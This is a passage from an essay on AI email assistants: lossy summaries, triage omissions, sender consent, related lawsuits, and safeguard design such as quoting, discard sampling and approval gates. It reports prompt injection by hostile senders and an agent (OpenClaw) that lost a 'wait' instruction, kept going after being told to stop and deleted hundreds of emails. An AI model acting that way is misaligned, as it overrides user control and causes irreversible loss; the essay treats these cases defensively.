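Marketers have begun to adapt to AI summaries, and Zeta Global describes three approaches. A company can write for the summary by limiting an email to one simple offer and adding code that Gmail may use to display the deal. It can try to prevent mistakes in the summary by using clear subject lines, using text instead of images, and putting the main message near the top. Or it can fill its emails with video, games and personalized material that a summary can't capture, so that subscribers learn to ignore summaries.

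Much of this is harmless, and a clear subject line also helps human readers. Zeta Global, which has services to sell, believes that the extra code makes summaries more accurate, but it gives no measurements and admits that the effect is hard to measure. If it's right, summaries may preserve a shop's discount more reliably than Joan's condition, because Joan has no marketing team to help her write for a model.

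In January 2025, Startup Daily's *Apple pulled its news AI after it went rogue* reported that Apple Intelligence had presented obvious scams as mail that needed action. One Australian's iPhone reportedly prioritized a fake tax office message and summarized it as a pending income tax matter of 751.23 Australian dollars. The scammer needn't have known anything about Apple's software, because scams usually claim to be urgent and triage is meant to pick out urgent messages. The summary may also have made the scam more convincing by replacing the sender's wording with a neat sentence in the phone's usual style.

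These individual reports don't show how often this happens. A sender can also include text intended to make the model serve the sender instead of the user, which security specialists call prompt injection. This is one reason to limit what an assistant can do without asking the user.

Mistakes that a sender wants to cause are harder to put a number on than accidental ones. Let *s* be the share of incoming mail that is hostile. Then:

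overall accuracy = (1 − *s*) × accuracy on ordinary mail + *s* × accuracy on hostile mail

If 1% of the mail is hostile and the assistant is right about 99% of ordinary messages, its overall accuracy is 99.01% if it catches every hostile message and 98.01% if it catches none. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise 98% accuracy for an assistant that missed every hostile message.

The error rate can also change after testing. If a summarizer drops the condition in Joan's email, that gives her no reason to write more emails like it. But a scammer whose message gets through can send it to a million people the next day. Lena's random sample of 300 discarded messages could put an upper limit on last month's errors, but not on those that someone causes deliberately next month.

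### What the senders agreed to

Joan wrote her email for Lena. She may not know that Lena's mail program summarizes messages, and nobody asked whether she minded. Lena can turn the feature off, but Joan can't.

At many companies, senders can mark emails as confidential, and the company can set rules that stop software from processing them. In early 2026, these protections failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. According to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*, a code error let the assistant read and summarize confidential emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Microsoft detected the fault on 21 January and began deploying a fix in early February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent threads presumably also include incoming messages, so Copilot may have processed the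 words of people outside the company too.

The fault may have done little harm. Microsoft told Fox News that users had written the affected emails themselves. TahawulTech reports that the notice about the fault also appeared on a support site for health service staff in England. But the NHS told the BBC that the emails' contents stayed with their creators and that the fault had not exposed patient information.

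Still, users would have had trouble discovering this fault from the summaries. If Copilot accurately summarized a confidential draft for the person who wrote it, nothing in the summary would show that the software had ignored the label. Checking a summary against its source can show whether it is accurate, but not whether the model was allowed to read the source.

Microsoft has since told administrators that Copilot users will see a message when a company policy blocks some content. Such a policy can also keep external emails out of Copilot's answers. That could protect Joan's messages, but the recipient's company decides whether to use one.

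Gmail's single switch for smart features limits even the recipient's choice. In *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, Hawkins (2026) complains that he can't use Gemini to build tables in Google Sheets unless he also lets it read his email, though he accepts that this makes some sense for people who want to turn everything off. A user may leave the setting on only for the spreadsheet feature, so her choice isn't good evidence that she wants Gemini to read her mail, and it is even weaker evidence that the people who write to her do.

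The default has also led to a lawsuit, *Thele v. Google*, which began in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Google turned on Gemini for Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' consent. They rely partly on a 1967 California law that bans secret recording of confidential communications unless all parties agree, according to California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool*. "All parties" would seem to include senders, but the National Law Review reports that the proposed class covers people in the United States with Google accounts, so it excludes senders who use only other providers.

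A federal judge, Noel Wise, dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to revise their complaint. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that she did so mainly because they hadn't alleged that Gemini had affected their own data. Google denies any wrongdoing. Wen, a lawyer writing on the blog Inside Class Actions, concludes from the ruling that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could have done. Her firm's lawyers defend technology companies in such cases, but her account matches the judge's reasoning.

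That requirement is hard to meet for the same reason summaries are hard to check. A user can't see which messages a model processed in the background, so she may have no evidence even if it processed all of them. The judge also found no immediate threat of future harm, partly because the plaintiffs could turn the feature off. That reasoning doesn't apply to Joan, who has no setting to turn it off.

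The plaintiffs filed a third version of the case, and Google asked the court to dismiss it permanently, Bowie (2026) reported on 30 September in *Google Looks To Toss 'Implausible' Amended AI Spying Action*. Google argued that its privacy policy allows it to collect this kind of data automatically.

Robertson reported in 2013 that Judge Lucy Koh had let email users proceed with a similar claim, a wiretapping suit over Gmail's scanning of messages for keywords (*Angry email users can take Google to court for keyword scanning*). But a more recent case involved people who, like Joan, hadn't chosen the software. They had phoned companies that used Google's AI customer service tools. A California judge dismissed the claims about calls to Home Depot in October and sent people who had called Verizon, Uber and Discover to arbitration (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer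 Service Calls*).

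## How should an assistant that reads private mail be designed?

Joan can't change how Lena's assistant handles her email, and Lena can change only a few settings, so most of the protection has to come from the assistant's developers. Better models will help. But developers also decide which words a model may rephrase and which actions need the user's permission, and those choices will matter as long as models make mistakes.

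### Quote the words that matter

Lena's summary lost the condition on Joan's offer because the model was free to reword the offer. A developer could require summaries to quote deadlines, amounts, conditions and requests word for word. Ordinary software can then search the thread for each quotation and reject the summary if one is missing. Unlike a second model, a text search can't misread the thread in the same way as the summarizer. The software can also take each sender's name from the message header, so that Marcus's objection never appears under Joan's name.

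The quotations should be whole sentences, because a fragment of Joan's email such as "We can take the files on Friday" can be exact and still be as misleading as the original summary. Lena also needs Joan's next sentence, "Otherwise the old deadline stands", so the software would need a rule for words such as "otherwise" that link one sentence to another.

Many short messages don't need a summary. The software can show a message whole if it has fewer than 40 words, not counting the signature and any repeated text. Lena would then have read Nora's "Fine, do what you want" instead of a guess about what her sister meant.

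The summary should also list what the model didn't read, such as an attachment or older messages that the software cut to save money. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* reports that Duet checks for updates hours apart and can miss some in between. A morning brief should therefore give the time of the last check. The software that prepares the mail already has this information and can add it without the model.

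Under these rules, Lena's summary on Monday afternoon might read:

- To do today: Owen asks, "Lena, can you get Ruth to look at the form today?"
- Joan's latest offer: "We can take the files on Friday, but only if I have the attached change form, signed, by noon on Wednesday. Otherwise the old deadline stands."
- Marcus objects: "please don't sign it until Ruth in finance has read it."
- Not read: the attached change form. Mail checked until 4 p.m. on Monday.

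The original summary had six words, and this one has 71. Lena can now see what she has to do today and why she shouldn't sign the form yet. But the last three emails in the thread have only 70 words together, and each has fewer than 40. Under the rule for short messages, the software would just show her those three emails and add the note about the form.

At 240 words a minute, the longer version takes about 16 seconds more to read than the original. If 10 of the 40 threads Lena sees in a day need the longer version, she spends less than three extra minutes reading. A lock screen has no room for 71 words, so a notification could give the subject without the outcome: "Joan, Marcus and Owen replied about the deadline." This is less useful than an accurate summary, but it doesn't lead Lena to think she has until Friday.

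The evidence for quoting is indirect. The eight participants in Lin and colleagues' study found short passages of source text useful, and Kambhamettu and colleagues showed that links to the source helped people who already had a question. Neither study tested whether quotations in an inbox help people catch errors.

Quoting also misses some errors. If the software garbles an email before the model receives it, as with the $427 book, the quotation will match the garbled text. The model may also quote Joan and Owen accurately and leave out Marcus. A crude remedy is to require the summary to mention everyone who wrote in the thread, which software can check against the headers. That would have restored Marcus's objection, but on a thread where fifteen people reply "Thanks!", it would produce a tedious list.

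A note about text the software hasn't read can become as easy to ignore as Google's standard warning if it appears on every summary. It should appear only when the software has skipped something in that thread.

### Keep the discard pile in view

When triage leaves out an email, the user has no summary or quotation to check, so triage needs other safeguards. An assistant could keep discarded messages in the ordinary inbox list, perhaps in gray, with a daily count such as "63 messages not shown". The Florida law firm that missed a court order had set its filter to delete suspicious mail permanently, so nobody could check it later. An assistant should also leave a message marked unread until the user opens it, so she can tell which messages she has read in full.

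If the messages the assistant passed over stay visible, Lena can find an email when Joan phones about it and see that the assistant passed over it. Keeping them visible won't lead her to the two important messages among 1,900, though. It also adds clutter, and a user who feels compelled to read 63 gray subject lines a day gains very little from triage.

Users should also be able to choose senders and subjects whose messages are always shown. Ordinary software should apply these rules before the model ranks anything, so that the model can't override them. Engadget reports that Duet's users will be able to set how often it messages them and about which topics. This is useful, but choosing a topic doesn't guarantee that the agent will recognize every message about it.

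A list like this catches more important mail by letting in more clutter. Of the 100 messages that Lena's assistant shows her each month, 38 are important. If her list adds 20 messages and one of them is important, recall rises from 95% to 97.5% and precision falls from 38% to 32.5%. That seems a good trade if the extra important message is an invoice. But the list has the same limits as the law firms' whitelists.

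### Show a few discards each day

The assistant could also show Lena five random discarded messages a day and ask whether any of them mattered. This would take her less than a minute a day, and in 30 days she would read 150 messages. If none of them mattered, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/150, or 2%, on the share of discarded messages that mattered. Two percent of 1,900 is 38 messages, as many as the assistant surfaced, so its recall could still be as low as 50%.

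A month in which Lena finds no important messages in the sample is therefore weak evidence that the filter works well, but she would probably notice a very bad filter. If the assistant had discarded 38 important messages, she would find three of them on average and would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If it had discarded only two, her chance of finding at least one would be 15%.

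After a year, Lena would have read 1,825 discards. If none of them mattered, the limit would be 0.16%, or about three important messages discarded a month, for a recall of at least 92%. But by then the provider may have replaced the model, and she may have stopped paying attention to five dull messages a day.

Sampling near the decision threshold would find mistakes faster. If the assistant's scores are any good, messages that fall just short are more likely to matter than those that score near zero. Suppose the assistant has discarded 20 important messages, and 16 of them are among the 200 highest-scoring discards. Lena would find one or two of the 20 by reading 150 random discards, but about 12 by reading 150 of those 200. The assistant could then use her answers to adjust its threshold.

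But she would learn nothing about the other 1,700 messages, including any serious errors, such as an offer of a free piano that the model had scored as advertising. To estimate recall, she would still need to check a random sample of those messages.

Pooling results across users would solve the problem of small samples. Each user's device could report to the provider how many randomly chosen discards she had reviewed and how many of those she had marked as important, without sending any text from her mail. Suppose 1,000 users each reviewed 150 discards and marked a total of 150 as important. The provider could then estimate that 0.1% of discards are important, with a margin of error below 0.02 percentage points. At that rate, someone with 1,900 discards a month would miss about two important messages a month.

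A provider that published this figure would give users a measured error rate, which Google's warnings lack. Separate counts for new and familiar senders would show whether the assistant was worse at judging mail from strangers. The figure would still be an average, so it might not describe Lena's mail, and the people who volunteered to review discards might differ from other users. A user's counts also reveal a little about her, but her device could add random noise to them that would largely cancel out across many users.

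Lawyers' elusion tests use the same statistics, so the mathematics is well established. But those tests can't show whether ordinary users would keep reviewing discards, because law firms pay people to do it.

### What approval gates cover

The personal agents released in autumn 2026 have more safeguards for what they do than for what they leave out. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), Duet is meant to get the user's permission before sending messages, paying for things, signing documents or deleting anything. A few days later, Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) described a narrower requirement for messages, covering "potentially sensitive" ones. It is therefore unclear whether Duet would ask before sending a routine reply.

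When Duet needs the user's approval, it shows a card with the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients of any message. The card is outside the model, so an instruction hidden in an email can't approve the action. Payments and new accounts always need the user's approval. Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or access someone else's account, even if the user approves. The Indian Express reports that an automated classifier approves other actions.

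OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse also have approval gates, and some products let users decide whether to have one. Claude became able to send replies in Gmail in August 2026, and 9to5Google reports that users choose whether it needs their approval first.

Duet shows Lena an approval card before it sends Joan a sensitive reply. It doesn't notify Lena when it leaves Joan's email out of the morning brief, though missing that email could do her more harm than a clumsy reply. Requiring approval for omissions wouldn't work, because Lena would have to approve 63 a day, and she would have to read the messages to do that properly.

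An assistant could at least report how much it left out or didn't open. Instead of only telling Lena that nothing is pressing, the brief could end with a line such as "66 new messages since 8 a.m. yesterday, 3 shown, 2 attachments not opened", followed by the subject lines of the two or three omitted messages that came closest to being shown. Lena could read this in a few seconds. She still wouldn't know whether the assistant chose well, but she would know where to start checking and that "nothing pressing" is a judgment about a particular set of messages.

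### An instruction that got lost

An approval gate also has to keep working throughout a long task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

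The inbox was so large that its contents filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can work with at once. The software then condensed the earlier material to make room, a step called compaction, and lost Yue's instruction to wait. The agent went on cleaning up the inbox. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes screenshots in which it proposed to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue told it to stop, but it continued, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. By the time she ran to her computer and shut down the processes, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails.

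Compaction is a kind of summarizing, and it apparently kept the task and dropped the condition, much as Lena's summary kept "Friday" and dropped "only if". This account comes from Yue's own posts, and she hadn't fully worked out the cause. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed something.

According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent had worked well for weeks on what Yue called her toy inbox, which she said had made her overconfident. Presumably the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so testing on it would not have revealed the fault.

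Afterwards the agent wrote a rule into its permanent memory file requiring it to get approval before any bulk action. This is safer than an instruction in the chat because the file survives compaction, but the model still has to follow the rule. A stronger safeguard is to have the software that carries out deletions block the command until the user approves it. If the agent only has to suggest deletions, it is better still to give it read-only access. This adds little inconvenience, since the user only has to grant further access when she wants the agent to act on its suggestions.

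Deleted mail should also stay recoverable for some weeks. The user needs a way to cut off the agent's access from any device, without having to remember the right wording in a panic. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw would have obeyed a message that contained only "stop", but she had phrased her orders differently.

### Do people catch mistakes when they approve?

People want to be asked for approval. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rated each one on scales from 1 to 5. When the agent emailed a professor, the students' wish for it to ask first averaged 4.65, far higher than for any other task, and their trust averaged 3.10, the lowest of the five. All 20 named the missing confirmation step as a concern, and one said the agent should have paused even though he had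 told it to send the email.

The students were much less concerned about approval when the agent selected information for them. The average was 2.85 for finding a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents and 2.40 for checking that an assignment was ready to submit, although a mistake in the second task could have lowered their grade. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people react to actions that are hard to undo and visible to others, though the tasks differed in too many ways for the study to isolate the cause. If most users feel the same, they will demand an approval step before the assistant sends anything and won't notice that triage has none.

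The study measured what people want but didn't test whether they approve the right things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of this with 1,053 paid testers, who were using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, and approving commands as they worked. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

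Anthropic's automated check, a separate classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only 6 of the commands it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, almost no more than the automated check alone.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it when it made the automated check the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a destructive command couldn't harm anything they owned. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the drop over the session fits the other evidence that people stop looking when they rarely find anything.

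Lena might do better with email, because she approves fewer actions and knows the people involved. But she may be judging the assistant's draft by the same faulty summary it was based on. If the summary reads "Deadline extended to Friday", a reply of "Thanks, you'll have the files on Friday" will look right to her. An approval card should therefore show the message she is answering next to the draft. She will still miss some errors, since the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation could see the patient's message and missed most of them.

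Approving a plan may work better than approving each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. This suggests that people think harder about plans, though some may reject a plan because they changed their minds rather than because they found a mistake.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people improve an agent's plans. They gave 248 people six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could intervene as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

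One plan combined two actions in one step, which caused the agent to miss a transaction. Nobody got the right result on this task without editing, compared with 10% to 13% with editing. In another task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose the wrong travel itinerary. Intervening raised the success rate from about 5% to more than 20%. Involvement helped in both tasks, but most people still failed to correct the error.

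People also made flawless plans worse. Three of the six plans started with a perfect score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. Being involved increased people's mental load without making them better at judging when to trust the agent. Participants struggled with plausible plans, and today's models probably produce more of those than the weaker agents of 2025 did.

Approval still gives Lena the final say over what is sent in her name, which the students clearly valued, but it can't be the main way to find errors.

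### What developers ask of their models

Developers can also train a model to report bad news and unfinished work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version tells models not to mislead users by stating falsehoods or by deliberately withholding information that would change what users understand. *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document by Askell and Carlsmith, says that deliberately creating a false impression with true statements is deception, and it asks Claude to share relevant information by default. Both documents ask models to be open about uncertainty and about what they haven't done.

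An email from the arts council to Lena might praise the theater's spring season for two paragraphs, then say that the council won't renew the theater's grant in June. The summary might read "The arts council praised the spring season." That is true, but if the model left out the grant to spare Lena's feelings, it broke both companies' rules. An honest summary could still be kind, but it would have to include the news: "The arts council won't renew the grant in June. It praised the spring season."

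More likely, the model was limited to one sentence and chose the subject that took up most of the letter. It didn't deliberately withhold anything, so a rule against deliberate deception doesn't clearly apply, but Lena is just as badly off. Anthropic's request that Claude share relevant information comes closer to covering this case. But a model can follow that request only if it recognizes that the grant matters more than the praise, which this model failed to do.

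The rules on uncertainty are easier to apply. A model that can't tell whether Nora is agreeing or angry shouldn't report that she agrees, but it can quote her. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says the company trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of making an assumption. Claude checks with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. But a summary card usually gives the model no way to ask a question, so quoting the email is the closest it can come to pausing.

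A model can report that it hasn't read an attachment only if its input shows that there was one. If the software removes the file without leaving a note, even a model that reliably discloses gaps in its work will write as if it had read everything. The developer therefore has to include a note in the model's input about whatever the software removed.

These documents set out what the companies intend, not how often their models comply. In *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior might not always match the document's ideals. Anthropic also says there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how reliably agents flag uncertainty. A developer could test whether summaries omit bad news by writing a few hundred letters like the arts council's and counting the summaries that leave out the refusal. Neither document governs Gmail's summaries,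 which come from Google's model, Gemini.

### Does all this bring back the overload?

Lena uses an assistant because she has too much to read. The assistant may seem to hand that work back to her if it gives her longer summaries, five discarded emails a day, notes about attachments and cards to approve.

This design would add about five minutes to Lena's day if she spent 15 seconds on each of five approvals. The longer summaries take less than three minutes and the discards take 50 seconds. Dillon and colleagues estimated that regular Copilot users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, or about 43 minutes per working day. If Lena saved as much, she would still be about 38 minutes ahead each day.

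The objection is stronger when it concerns attention. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as permission requests piled up, so every unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less effective. People also switch off safeguards that interrupt them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told the program to stop asking about a common type of command. The company acknowledged when explaining Duet's gates that "too many requests teach people to tap through them", according to Help Net Security.

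This is a reason to prefer safeguards that don't require a response. Lena can ignore a quotation or a gray subject line, and it will still be there if she becomes suspicious. A request for approval stops her work, so an assistant should make few of them. The daily discards take more attention than a quotation but less than an approval request, and a user whose mail rarely matters might reasonably turn them off.

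The earlier rule for opening a thread can also show when the assistant should ask for approval. Suppose 1% of its proposed actions are seriously wrong, and Lena takes ten seconds to review each one. If she catches 13.6% of the bad ones, as the testers did, asking her is worthwhile only when a mistake would lose her more than about two hours (10 seconds/(0.01 × 0.136)). If she catches only 5%, the threshold is more than five and a half hours. Signing a contract can do that much damage, but few routine replies can.

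### Match the safeguard to the stakes

The safeguards should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether the user could undo it. The table gives one possible set of defaults.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little at stake** | Summarizing a newsletter or archiving a receipt: the assistant acts without asking and keeps a log | Accepting a lunch invitation: the user approves the first few replies, then may let the assistant send similar ones |
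| **A lot at stake** | Summarizing a contract thread or a bill: the assistant quotes the key sentences or shows the whole message | Signing a form, making a payment or permanently deleting mail: the user approves each action with the source message in view |

Users should be able to change these defaults. Anthropic already lets people allow, block or require approval for each kind of action that Claude can take. But Pochampally and colleagues warn that if a permission system is too complex, users may choose the most permissive or most restrictive setting. They proposed different rules for different kinds of action but didn't test them, so the case for such a scheme is mostly inferred from how people behaved without one.

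The hardest part is deciding which row a message belongs in. A model that misses Joan's condition may also classify her email as trivial. Where it can, the software should therefore rely on signs that need little judgment, such as an amount of money, an attachment, a request for a signature or a sender on Lena's list. These signs will send some harmless mail to the bottom row, and Lena will spend a few seconds reading each of those messages. When the signs and the model disagree, the software should apply the more cautious treatment.

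The right column also changes with time. If the assistant leaves out Joan's email on Monday, the mistake is easy to undo because the email is still in the mailbox. After noon on Wednesday, undoing it may be impossible. An assistant could look for dates in the discard pile and bring back any unopened message a day before its date arrives. This would have given Lena until Wednesday to get the form signed, but it would not have helped with Owen's same-day request.

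Shops put dates in their emails too, so reminders about when each sale ends would fill the list with advertising. A developer could limit the rule to messages from individual people, but then it would miss the school notice that Gmail filed under Updates.
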